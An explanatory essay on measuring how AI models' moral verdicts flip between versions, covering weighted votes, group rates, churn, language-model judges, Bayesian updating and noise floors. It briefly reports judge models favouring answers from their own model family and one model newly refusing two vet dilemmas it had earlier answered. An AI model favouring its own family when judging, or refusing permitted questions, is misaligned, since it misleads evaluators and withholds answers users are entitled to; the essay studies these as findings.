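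Suppose that in the 1,000-case example most people are wrong about one kind of case, such as the harsh treatment of animals, and that all other reference answers are right. The new version switches to the true verdict on all 20 of these cases, and each switch counts as a negative flip. The true NFR is then 2.0% rather than 4.0%, and the true positive flip rate is 9.0%. Knowing that 2% of the reference answers were wrong would not be enough to recover these figures. The correction gives an NFR of (0.98 × 4.0% − 0.02 × 7.0%) ÷ 0.96 = 3.9%, because it assumes that the mistakes are spread evenly over all cases, when all of them are in cases counted as negative flips.

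Condorcet's theorem doesn't help here either, because people who share an upbringing or a prejudice do not err independently. If each is more likely to be wrong than right, asking more of them makes a wrong majority more likely. Finding such errors requires arguing about the cases themselves.

### Counting every vote

A researcher can avoid choosing one reference answer by treating each flip as a loss for the people who hold the old verdict and a gain for those who hold the new one:

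weighted NFR = (share of people who hold the old verdict, added up over all flips) ÷ all cases

The 40 flips away from the majority verdict contribute 10 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.55 = 25.5. The 70 flips towards it contribute 20 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.45 = 24.5, because some people held the old verdict there too. The total is 50, so the weighted NFR is 5.0%. Using the shares who hold the new verdict instead gives a weighted positive flip rate of 6.0%. The net gain of 1.0 percentage point is the rise in the average share of people who agree with the model's verdict.

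The calculation is the same as for label error, except that e is now the share of people who dissent from the majority on each case. Someone who thinks the dissenters are mistaken would correct the rate from 5.0% back to 4.0%, while someone who thinks their views count would leave it at 5.0%. They agree on how people voted, so collecting more votes would not settle the dispute.

Counting every vote fits most naturally with expressivism, the view that a moral verdict expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and does not describe a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* entry discusses whether moral disagreements are conflicts of belief or clashes of "conative" attitudes, such as desires. A strong point for expressivism is that it explains how two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether the act was wrong. It also explains why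 moral views tend to move people to act. On this view, a 55 to 45 split can accurately measure people's attitudes, with no hidden correct label.

However, expressivism does not require equal weights. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn hold that people can still sensibly call a moral attitude mistaken, and someone who does so has no obvious reason to give a cruel attitude as much weight as a considerate one.

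The weighted and majority measures can also rank two updates in opposite orders. Suppose one update corrects 10 cases on which 90% of people agree with the new verdict, and another corrects 30 cases on which 55% do. The majority measure rises 1.0 point for the first update and 3.0 for the second, while the weighted measure rises 0.8 and 0.3. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for models that rate other models' outputs. Two scoring rules will rank some pairs of systems in opposite orders unless one always rises when the other does.

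Many researchers who study human disagreement prefer to compare whole distributions of answers. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that evaluation must use such measures wherever the variation in labels is not due to error. "Learning With Disagreements", a series of research competitions, has developed several. Entrants in the 2025 edition predicted what share of people would choose each label (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, but none covered moral judgments.

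The organisers scored predictions for irony by Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 55% of people say "permissible", a version that always gives that verdict has a distance of 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, and one that always gives the verdict "wrong" has a distance of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1. For versions that always give the same verdict on a case, the weighted net gain is half the fall in average Manhattan distance.

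The two measures can favour different versions when a version varies its answers. Suppose 55% of people say "permissible" and 45% say "wrong". A version that gives the two answers in those proportions has a distance of zero, which is a perfect score, but a randomly chosen user who asks once will agree with its answer 50.5% of the time, compared with 55% for a version that always says "permissible". Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to distributional scores in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, so they ask what share of people would agree with each decision. That question also suits a chatbot that gives one verdict. A distributional score is more suitable if the chatbot is supposed to tell users how opinion divides, and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that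 majority-based scores penalise models for expressing well-founded uncertainty.

Current practice may satisfy neither aim on contested cases. Russo and colleagues put each dilemma to models as many times as people had judged it. The models often gave one dominant verdict, usually "acceptable", even where people were almost evenly split. On those dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's GPT models differed from the human share by an average of about 34 percentage points.

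Distributions also help when there are more than two verdicts. For labels with a natural order, the competition used Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps the model's answer is from people's answers. Suppose 55% of people say "permissible", 20% "it depends" and 25% "wrong". The verdict "wrong" is an average of 1.3 steps from people's verdicts, and "it depends" is 0.8 steps away. By this measure, a change from "wrong" to "it depends" is an improvement, whereas the ordinary NFR doesn't count it and the extended NFR counts it as a full loss.

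Every version of this approach depends on votes that reflect what people really think. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Gordon and colleagues try to separate such slips from each person's "primary label", the answer they would give most often if asked repeatedly. They estimate the slip rate from questions the same people answered more than once.

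They applied this to a well-known test of detecting toxic comments, on which developers had reported scores of 0.95. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. After the adjustment, even a perfect predictor of the majority label would score only 0.73, because so many people's stable opinions differ from the majority's. In the moral example, if 10% of votes were slips, removing them would raise a recorded majority of 90% to full agreement but a recorded 55% only to 56%. The weighted net gain would rise from 1.0 point to 1.25.

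### A separate rate for each group or user

If the same people judge every case, the weighted NFR of 5.0% is the average of their individual rates, and some of them may lose much more than others. A researcher can instead compute a rate for each group:

NFR for a group = cases where the old version gave the group's verdict and the new version does not ÷ all cases

Suppose that 55% of the people belong to group A and 45% to group B. The groups take opposite sides on all 80 contested flips, with A in the majority each time, and most members of both groups agree on the other 30. Using each group's own majority as its reference gives:

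| | NFR | Positive flip rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 4.0% | 7.0% | +3.0 points |
| **Group B** | 6.0% | 5.0% | −1.0 point |

For group B, the 50 contested flips towards the overall majority are losses and the 30 away from it are gains. The update makes the model worse by B's standards, but the ordinary NFR uses group A's figures for everyone.

These separate rates fit moral relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* entry describes as the thesis that the truth or justification of moral judgments is relative to the moral standard of some person or group. Prominent defenders include Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz, David Velleman and David Wong. Relativism offers an explanation for deep and widespread moral disagreement without assuming that one side misses a truth the other sees. If relativism is right, there may be no single correct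 rate behind the two rows of the table. Xu and Jurgens describe a statistical counterpart called NUTMEG, which infers a separate true label for each demographic group, whereas older methods infer one for everyone.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* entry lists objections to relativism that also apply to the measure. One is that relativism ignores diversity within a culture. Members of group B disagree with one another too, so B's reference answer is itself a majority verdict, with all the problems described above. Another is that relativism leaves a society unable to criticise itself. If B's majority defines what is right for B, a reformer within B is wrong until most of the group agrees, and a model that adopts the reformer's verdict before then produces a negative flip.

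It is also hard to choose which groups to use. Xu and Jurgens report that gender, age, race and politics affect how people label some socially sensitive material, but warn that a person's group is not a uniform guide to their judgments. In one study they cite, moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Separate flip rates for each country could therefore miss the main disagreement, which may be among people within each country.

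The smallest group is a single user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) studied compatibility for individual users, such as a doctor who uses a diagnostic model mainly for moles on the face.

Bansal and colleagues had proposed training that adds a penalty for new mistakes. Martinez and colleagues gave extra weight to cases from the user's own history, tried eight ways of setting the weights, and used held-out data to choose the best one for each user. They scored the results by how much accuracy a model kept at each level of compatibility. In a test of predicting whether students would answer questions correctly, the score improved by about 23% on average for ten students, with individual results ranging from a slight loss to a gain of over 300%. Personalising for groups helped less, with average gains of about 13% for household roles in an income dataset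 and 5% for racial categories in a dataset on reoffending.

However, their formula uses the same correct answer for everyone, and users differ only in which cases they meet. That makes sense for moles, since a mole is cancerous or not whoever examines it. To apply the idea to contested moral cases, a researcher would have to let the answer vary as well:

NFR for a user = cases where the old version gave the user's own verdict and the new version does not ÷ cases the user meets

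Hardly any user will supply verdicts on hundreds of cases, so a researcher would probably have to predict them. The 2025 competition tested how well systems could predict individual annotators' labels in its four datasets. On the irony dataset, the best team's predictions were wrong 28.9% of the time, little better than the 31.6% for a baseline that always chose the most frequent label. If predictions of moral verdicts were equally unreliable and their errors were random, a true net gain of 3.0 points for a user would be measured as 1.3. The systems had seen earlier answers from every annotator they were tested on, so predictions for a new user would probably be worse.

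The errors are probably not random either. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models built to predict individual annotators do worse on people who disagree more with the other annotators. Those are the users whose personal references would differ most from the majority verdict.

Even with perfect predictions, a version could get a personal NFR of zero by telling each user what they already believed. This is a problem because a good moral adviser sometimes has to disagree with the person asking.

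### A set of acceptable verdicts

On some questions, more than one answer may be reasonable. A researcher can list the acceptable verdicts for each case and count only the flips that cross the boundary of that set:

set-based NFR = cases where the old verdict is acceptable and the new one is not ÷ all cases

Suppose a verdict is acceptable if at least 20% of people hold it. A flip from one acceptable verdict to another is then neutral. Both verdicts meet the threshold in all 80 contested flips, so the set-based negative flip rate is 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1.0%, the positive flip rate is 2.0%, and the neutral flip rate is 8.0%.

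Snoswell and colleagues make the best case for this approach, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls. They argue that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain complexity. People in a pluralistic society generally demand only that others be reasonable, not that they hold particular views, and Snoswell and colleagues would hold models to the same standard. They define a reasonable agent as one that reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Unlike relativism, this view doesn't tie each answer to a group, since one person can regard both answers as reasonable.

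The set-based NFR checks only whether verdicts stay within the acceptable range. A new version could switch from "permissible" to "wrong" on one white lie and from "wrong" to "permissible" on an almost identical one. Both flips would count as neutral, even though the new version treats similar cases differently. Justifications can also change without a flip. Machidon and colleagues found that models often gave the same verdicts as people but appealed to different moral principles, such as citing respect where people cited a broken promise.

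The NFR depends heavily on how much support the researcher requires for a verdict to pass. If 10% is enough, every flip in the example is neutral and the NFR is zero. With any threshold above 10% and up to 45%, it is 1.0%. At 50%, only majority verdicts pass and the NFR is 4.0% again. A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the flips can make the same update look harmless or harmful.

Votes are also poor evidence of what people find acceptable. A 55 to 45 split could come from people who think both answers are reasonable and pick one because the survey requires it, or from two camps that each consider the other's answer indefensible. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers cannot in general distinguish such situations, even if nobody makes a mistake. To tell them apart, the survey has to offer a response for every combination of acceptable answers. For a moral case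 with two verdicts, that means adding an option such as "either is reasonable", or asking people to mark every verdict they would accept. In simulations, one rating per item with the extra option worked as well for choosing a rating model as three ratings without it.

A better survey still records opinions about what is reasonable, which can also be wrong. Most people in a prejudiced society might call a cruel verdict reasonable and a humane one absurd. A developer could instead take the set of acceptable verdicts from ethicists or a written policy, but would then have to defend that choice to users who reject it.

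Researchers can also decide which flips matter by grouping the verdicts in advance. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked models to judge personal conflicts from the same forum that Russo and colleagues used. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or say there was not enough information. The researchers separated flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame from flips that did not. For example, the narrator is still to blame when a verdict changes from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault".

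Grouping also makes scoring more reliable. Two people sorting models' free-form advice into the five categories agreed 66% of the time, compared with 89% when they judged only whether the advice blamed the narrator. But the broader categories hide some changes that would matter to most users, such as a switch between full and shared blame.

By design, a set-based NFR doesn't count the switches between acceptable answers that Echterhoff and colleagues warned about. If all 80 neutral flips in the example went from "permissible" to "wrong", the new version would be much stricter than the old one, but the set-based NFR would still be 1.0%.

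## Measuring flips without a trusted reference answer

All the rates described so far require reference answers, even if these are only lists of acceptable verdicts. A developer may not have any, because polling people on thousands of moral cases is expensive, and users who disagree with the majority may reject the result. The developer can still count how many verdicts changed, ask another AI model which ones got better, or estimate how probable each possible answer is.

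### Churn

Measuring churn, the share of cases on which two versions differ, requires no reference answers. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, defined it for models that companies retrain repeatedly. They pointed out that a labelled test set is often too small to compare two releases. If a change to a model affects 0.1% of its answers, only 10 answers in a test of 10,000 will differ, and at least 9 of those must be improvements for the result to be statistically significant. Engineers therefore often run both models on a huge unlabelled collection of examples and have people label only those where the models differ.

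This procedure would save work on moral cases. In the 1,000-case example, the old and new versions differ on 110 cases. A researcher can calculate both flip rates by collecting people's judgments on only those 110, since the other 890 contain no flips.

Without such judgments, churn reveals little about whether an update improved the model. Suppose one model is 90% accurate and its successor 91%. If the successor keeps every right answer and corrects a few errors, churn is 1%. If the two models never err on the same example, churn is 19%, and only 10 of every 19 changes are improvements. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn never exceeds the sum of the two error rates, so 19% is the maximum here. Cormier and colleagues calculate that labelling 10 changed answers is enough to establish the improvement in the low-churn case, but the high-churn case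 takes almost 1,000.

Moral disagreement also makes an improvement harder to detect. In the 1,000-case example, 70 flips go towards the majority verdict and 40 go away from it. By a similar calculation, a researcher needs about 140 flips to be fairly sure of detecting an advantage of that size. If one randomly chosen person judges each flip, the expected split is only 60 to 50, and the researcher needs about 1,300 flips.

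Limiting churn blocks improvements along with losses, so low churn is not a goal in itself. Cormier and colleagues call less churn better for a fixed gain in accuracy, but measuring that gain on moral cases requires reference answers. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) prove that training a new model to imitate the old one's outputs is equivalent to limiting churn.

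Churn is more useful when the change itself causes trouble, as for a company that has hired reviewers to handle a certain number of "wrong" verdicts. It can also help a developer find unstable cases in advance. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) compared models that are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases, such as whether to approve a particular loan. The cases they disagreed on often included most of those that flipped after a later update. A developer could look for unstable moral cases in the same way, although training many copies of a large language model would be expensive.

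Splitting churn by direction also needs no reference answers. If 80 of the 110 flips went from "permissible" to "wrong" and 30 went the other way, the share of "wrong" verdicts rose by 5 percentage points, so the new version is stricter. People may disagree about whether that is an improvement, but a developer would want to know about the change if it was unintended.

### Asking another model to judge

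Researchers often have a language model, known as a judge, compare two answers and pick the better one. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts a negative flip whenever a judge rates the new version's answer below the old version's. The paper's negative flip rates for the same update varied with the judge. The method works for free text and takes little human effort.

When there are only two possible verdicts, picking the better one means deciding the case, so the judge's verdicts become the reference answers. If the old version is the judge and sticks to its earlier verdicts, all 110 flips count as negative and the NFR is 11.0%. If the new version is the judge, all 110 count as positive and the NFR is zero. Any other judge will produce a rate between these two.

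Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, on multiple-choice questions with known answers so that they could check the results. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The second problem is serious for updates, because if a new version corrects a moral error that the judge shares, the change counts as a negative flip.

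Judges also do worse when they have no answer key. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a Claude Opus judge without the key rejected 30.7% of the correct answers to quantitative questions about a type of solar cell. Researchers could compute a key for those questions, but not for a contested moral case.

A judge may also favour models related to it. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer about 600 prompts and score the answers, and used human ratings to measure quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings would predict, and also favoured other models from their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias.

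Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared how different judges treated the same model's answers. In all four families of openly available models they tested, the judge from the model's own family supported its answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This seems to be partly because text from their own family is more predictable to judges, and adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61%. The effect may be smaller for one-word verdicts, which leave little room for familiar phrasing.

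An old version and its successor usually belong to the same family, so a judge that prefers that family could help both equally. The more relevant risk is a judge that favours whichever version is closer to itself, and the evidence for this is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B tended to favour its successors when judging text about images. But *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found no sign of favouritism when GPT-5.6 Luna checked whether answers from its successor, GPT-6 Luna, contained critical information. GPT-5.6 Luna was stricter than the other judge, Qwen3.8 Flash, on every model tested, and the gap was largest for GPT-6 Luna.

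Favouritism is harder to establish for moral verdicts. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' method needs human ratings that measure quality, and people disagree about which moral verdict is better. A judge that usually agrees with the new version may be biased, or its training may have given it similar moral views. Awuni and colleagues' method does not need human ratings, but it can only show that judges differ, so someone still has to decide which judge is right.

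Researchers can present each pair of answers in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Researchers can also use judges from several developers, but those judges may make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If moral errors are similarly correlated, agreement among three judges is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

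A safer use of a judge is to identify what an answer recommends. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used GPT-4o to classify whether other models' advice on moral dilemmas supported a given action. The researchers chose a judge outside the group of tested models to avoid favouritism, and two of them labelled 100 answers by hand as a check. This method turns free text into verdicts, so a researcher can measure churn without using the judge to decide which verdict is better.

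### Estimating how probable each answer is

Träuble and colleagues use the models' known error rates to estimate how probable each label is, and they update stored image labels based on those probabilities. A researcher can apply the same steps to a moral case on which the old version's verdict is "wrong" and the new version's is "permissible".

The method starts with a prior, the probability of each answer before any model has given a verdict. With no other information, each answer gets 50%. The researcher also needs each model's error rates, estimated on separate cases with known answers. Suppose the old version is right 80% of the time and the new one 85%, whichever answer is correct.

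The researcher then updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. This means multiplying each answer's current probability by the chance that the model would give its verdict if that answer were correct, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100%. After the old version's verdict, "wrong" has a probability of 80% and "permissible" 20%. The new version's verdict changes these as follows:

permissible: 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17

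wrong: 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12

Dividing each by their sum, 0.29, gives posterior probabilities of 59% for "permissible" and 41% for "wrong". These serve as the prior when another version arrives.

The last step is to decide whether to change the stored verdict. The rule is to change it only if

probability of the new verdict ÷ probability of the old verdict > cost of a negative flip ÷ benefit of a positive flip

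The left side is 0.17 ÷ 0.12, or about 1.4, so the verdict changes under a plain rule, which treats a negative flip as exactly as bad as a positive flip is good. If a negative flip is 10 times as bad, the verdict stays. Changing it would then require the new version to be more than 40 times as likely to be right as wrong (10 × 0.80 ÷ 0.20), which means a reliability above 97.6%. If a negative flip is only twice as bad, the reliability would still have to exceed 88.9%.

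Träuble and colleagues tested the method on images by simulating 16 updates on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Always storing the newest model's prediction gave an average NFR of 6.05% per update and a final accuracy of 79.2%. The 10-to-1 rule reduced the NFR to 0.53% and still reached 77.0% accuracy.

When there are only two verdicts and a single reliability figure for each version, every disagreement gets the same probabilities, so the rule accepts either all of the new version's changes or none of them. The plain rule amounts to using whichever version is more reliable overall. The rule can distinguish between cases only if reliability varies with the correct answer or more than two versions have given verdicts. Under the 10-to-1 rule, the stored verdict would change only if two further versions with 85% reliability also gave the verdict "permissible".

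### Reliability and shared errors

The reliability figures have to come from cases with known answers, which for moral verdicts probably means settled cases. A version that is 85% reliable on those may do much better or worse on contested ones. Träuble and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by estimating reliability on ImageNet and applying it to ObjectNet, a collection of more varied and difficult photographs. The estimates were far too high, since always using the newest model gave a final accuracy of only 31.9% on ObjectNet. The 10-to-1 rule still cut the average NFR from 5.62% to 0.37%, but it lowered final accuracy by 3.2 points.

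That result is encouraging, but the newer models were generally better on both collections. A new version that does better on settled moral cases could do worse on contested ones. The plain rule would then follow the wrong version, and nobody could check this without trusted answers to the contested cases.

It is also unclear what reliability means on a case that divides people. Träuble and colleagues mention a photograph that could show either a zucchini or a cucumber. Their method selects uncertain images to re-evaluate, so it could keep selecting this one. They suggest separating uncertainty that further evidence can reduce from uncertainty that it cannot. A moral case with probabilities close to 50% raises the same problem. The models may be unreliable on it, or it may have no single correct answer.

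The method also assumes that, for any given correct answer, the versions err independently. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably false for models trained on the same data. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same basic design, and for more accurate models.

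In the 1,000-case example, the old version is right on 82% of cases and the new one on 85%. If their errors were independent, the new version would be right in 55% of disagreements, but it is right in 70 out of 110, or 64%. The method would also put the chance that a shared verdict is right at 96%, when the true figure is 780 out of 890, or 88%. It therefore underestimates how often the more accurate version is right when the two disagree, and overestimates how often they are right when they agree.

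With two possible verdicts, a researcher can correct the first error by using the measured churn:

odds that the new verdict is right = (churn + gain in accuracy) ÷ (churn − gain in accuracy) = (11 + 3) ÷ (11 − 3) = 1.75

These odds match the 70 positive and 40 negative flips. But the gain in accuracy comes from the two reliability figures, so the correction is only as accurate as those figures.

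### Can a moral answer have a probability?

The 59% in the worked case means that the new verdict should be right in 59% of many similar cases. This prediction makes sense only if moral cases have right answers. Even if they do, some philosophers doubt that a moral claim can have a probability other than 0% or 100%.

Andrew Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, explains why the usual kinds of probability seem not to fit moral claims. A basic moral claim, if true, is arguably true necessarily, so unlike a coin toss, it has no chance of turning out otherwise. It is also timeless, so there is no frequency with which it comes true. The probability could instead be a person's level of confidence, since people clearly can be fairly confident of a moral claim without being certain. Sepielli finds this account incomplete because a Nazi's confidence in a monstrous moral view does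 not excuse acting on it, so it must be possible for such confidence to be mistaken.

Sepielli himself proposes that a statement such as "pushing the man is probably wrong" expresses the speaker's confidence without being a report about the speaker. It can therefore be mistaken, just as "it will rain" can. His example is a trolley case like the footbridge dilemma. One reason to think pushing is wrong is the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is merely foreseen. If the doctrine is false, it becomes more probable that one ought to push, but not certain, because other objections may remain.

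This account of how people weigh moral arguments is plausible, but it doesn't explain how to settle on a number. Sepielli accepts that it is hard to say what information a moral probability should depend on. Expressivists may have a further problem. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that views on which moral judgments are not beliefs cannot account for moral uncertainty.

Other critics say that moral probabilities should not guide decisions even if they exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* entry describes the view of Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on the ones they believe. Harman argues that if it depended on their beliefs, ignorance of basic morality would be an excuse. The main reply is that people cannot easily find out which principles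 are true and have to decide anyway. A developer who must choose between two verdicts has the same problem.

For someone who accepts moral probabilities, a close counterpart to the plain rule is "My Favorite Option," the principle that one should choose whatever is most likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this ignores how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an action would slightly benefit one person but massively harm a species of animal that has a 49% chance of having moral standing. The action is probably permissible, but it still seems reckless.

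The cost-ratio rule doesn't solve this problem, because it favors the old verdict, whatever it is. If we reverse the worked case, the old version's verdict on a beating is "permissible" and the new version's is "wrong". "Wrong" now has a probability of 59%, and wrongly approving of a beating is surely worse than wrongly condemning one, but the 10-to-1 rule still keeps "permissible". A better rule for moral cases would weigh the disruption of changing a verdict separately from the moral seriousness of each possible mistake.

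The second weight is hard to set because a theory that forbids killing absolutely and one that counts only total welfare have no obvious common scale for how bad a mistake is. Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are impossible. Others look for values that the theories share, or rescale the theories so that each has influence in proportion to its probability.

The probabilities could also come from the developer's confidence in ethical theories, so the developer would not need to estimate the models' reliability. A developer with 60% confidence in theories that forbid pushing the man and 40% in theories that require it would count a flip from "no" to "yes" as 0.6 of a negative flip and 0.4 of a positive one. Adding up the negative parts over all flips and dividing by the number of cases gives an expected NFR. This is the weighted NFR formula with the developer's confidence in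 place of the share of people who hold each verdict.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) considers using such confidence levels to guide AI decisions and argues that they are not enough by themselves. For instance, theories that judge actions by their consequences work less well when there is little time or computing power to predict those consequences. The weights would therefore have to vary from case to case, and two developers with different moral views could calculate very different NFRs from the same verdicts.

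## Telling a changed verdict from ordinary variation

A language model's wording is usually partly random, so the same version may label a white lie "permissible" in one reply and "wrong" in the next. The rates described so far treat each version as having a single verdict on each case, and a researcher who asks each version only once will count some of this ordinary variation as flips.

### Flips from an unchanged model

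Suppose that a model's verdict on a case is "permissible" with probability 0.8 and "wrong" with probability 0.2. If a researcher asks twice, the probability that the two verdicts differ is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The model hasn't changed, yet 32% of such pairs look like flips. If "permissible" is the reference answer, 16% look like negative flips ("permissible" followed by "wrong") and 16% like positive ones. In general, if p is the probability that the model gives the reference answer to a case,

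expected NFR of an unchanged model = average of p × (1 − p) over all cases

This is the noise floor for the negative flip rate (NFR). Random variation affects churn and backward trust compatibility (BTC) as well. If the model has the same probability of giving the reference answer on every case, comparing it with itself gives:

| Probability of the reference answer | Churn | NFR | BTC |
|---|---|---|---|
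| **100%** | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **95%** | 9.5% | 4.8% | 95% |
| **80%** | 32% | 16% | 80% |
| **50%** | 50% | 25% | 50% |

A real model's verdicts are more consistent on some cases than on others. In the 1,000-case example, suppose that the old version always gives the same verdict on 850 cases and gives its usual verdict 80% of the time on the other 150. Two runs of the old version would then differ by about 48 flips, 24 of them negative. The update produced 40 negative flips, so variation of this size could account for more than half of them.

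Random variation biases NFR and BTC but not the measured gain in accuracy. An unchanged model produces as many positive flips as negative ones on average, so they cancel out in the accuracy gain, but NFR and BTC count only the negative flips.

Subtracting the noise floor from the NFR does not correct this. Suppose the old version gives the reference answer to a case 80% of the time and the new one 90%. If each version answers once, the expected NFR is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. Subtracting the old version's floor of 16% gives −8%, which is meaningless. We can use the floor to judge how large an NFR can be without any change in the model, but not to identify which flips are real.

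### Repeating each case

Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word, answers aren't fully repeatable in practice. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) saw some verdicts vary between identical requests at this setting.

This setting can also misrepresent what users experience. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "permissible" from 0.95 to 0.55. A model that always gives its more probable verdict shows no flip, although 45% of users at the ordinary setting will now get the opposite answer. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the verdict flips, although users would notice almost no change.

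It is therefore better to keep the setting users have and ask about each case several times. Taking the majority verdict removes much of the noise when a model has a clear tendency. If a model gives a particular verdict with probability 0.8, two single answers disagree 32% of the time, two majorities of three answers 19%, and two majorities of nine answers 4%.

Taking the majority of several answers hardly helps when the model is close to evenly divided. If the model gives one of two verdicts with probability 0.55, two single answers disagree 50% of the time, and two majorities of nine answers still disagree 47% of the time. In such cases, the researcher should record the share of answers that give a verdict, such as "permissible" in 6 of 10, and compare shares between versions.

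### Comparing the old version with itself

The next step is to run the whole test on the old version twice. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent identical prompts about 20 established moral dilemmas to three models on two occasions:

| | Time between runs | Same answer | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | two weeks | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | four weeks | 97.5% | 2.5% |
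| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | 14.4% |

GPT-5.6 Luna differed from itself more often than the two versions in the 1,000-case example differ from each other, which is on 11.0% of cases. Its average position on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its changes in the two directions almost cancelled out. These floors also show why a researcher can't use one model's floor for another.

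Comparing a model with itself gives a noise floor only if the model stays the same. Companies can alter an online model without changing its name. In Huang's data, a measure of how strongly Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the first option on the page fell by 0.091 in seven weeks, on the same scale from −1 to 1. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet, both of which it had answered before.

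The developer has the old version's parameters and can rerun it exactly. An outside researcher may only have verdicts saved months ago. Comparing those with the new version's verdicts would mix the effect of the update with that of any unannounced changes made after the verdicts were saved and before the update. If the old version is still available, the researcher should run both versions in the same period.

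### Changing the wording

A model can give the same verdict each time it reads a story, and that verdict can still depend on incidental wording. van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum and four models from 2024 and 2025. They gave every model each original story three times and took the majority verdict. They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edit the stories without changing the underlying conflict, and asked for one verdict on each edited story.

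Surface edits, such as deleting one sentence or mentioning the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, while changes of viewpoint, such as retelling the story in the third person, changed 24.3%. The viewpoint rewrites also removed the forum's jargon, so viewpoint may not explain the whole effect. In one case, the first-person rewrite only replaced the forum's abbreviation "AITA" with "Am I at fault" in the question "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?", and at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

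The three runs on the original stories give a noise floor, which is the share of stories on which the runs did not all agree. It was 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen2.5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within this floor and the effect of viewpoint is clearly above it.

The conclusion about viewpoint is sound, but the one about surface edits is doubtful because the two figures measure different things. The floor counts any disagreement among three answers, while the flip rate compares one answer with the majority of three. If a model wavers between only two verdicts on a case, the second kind of disagreement is between one third and two thirds as frequent as the first. A comparable floor would then be:

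| | Comparable noise floor | Flips under surface edits |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 1.3% to 2.6% | 7.3% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 2.1% to 4.1% | 7.1% |
| **Qwen2.5** | 3.3% to 6.5% | 7.6% |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 4.5% to 8.9% | 8.2% |

Surface edits probably changed some verdicts for three of the four models. Evaluators should compute the floor by the same rule as the flip rate, with the same number of answers on each side of the comparison.

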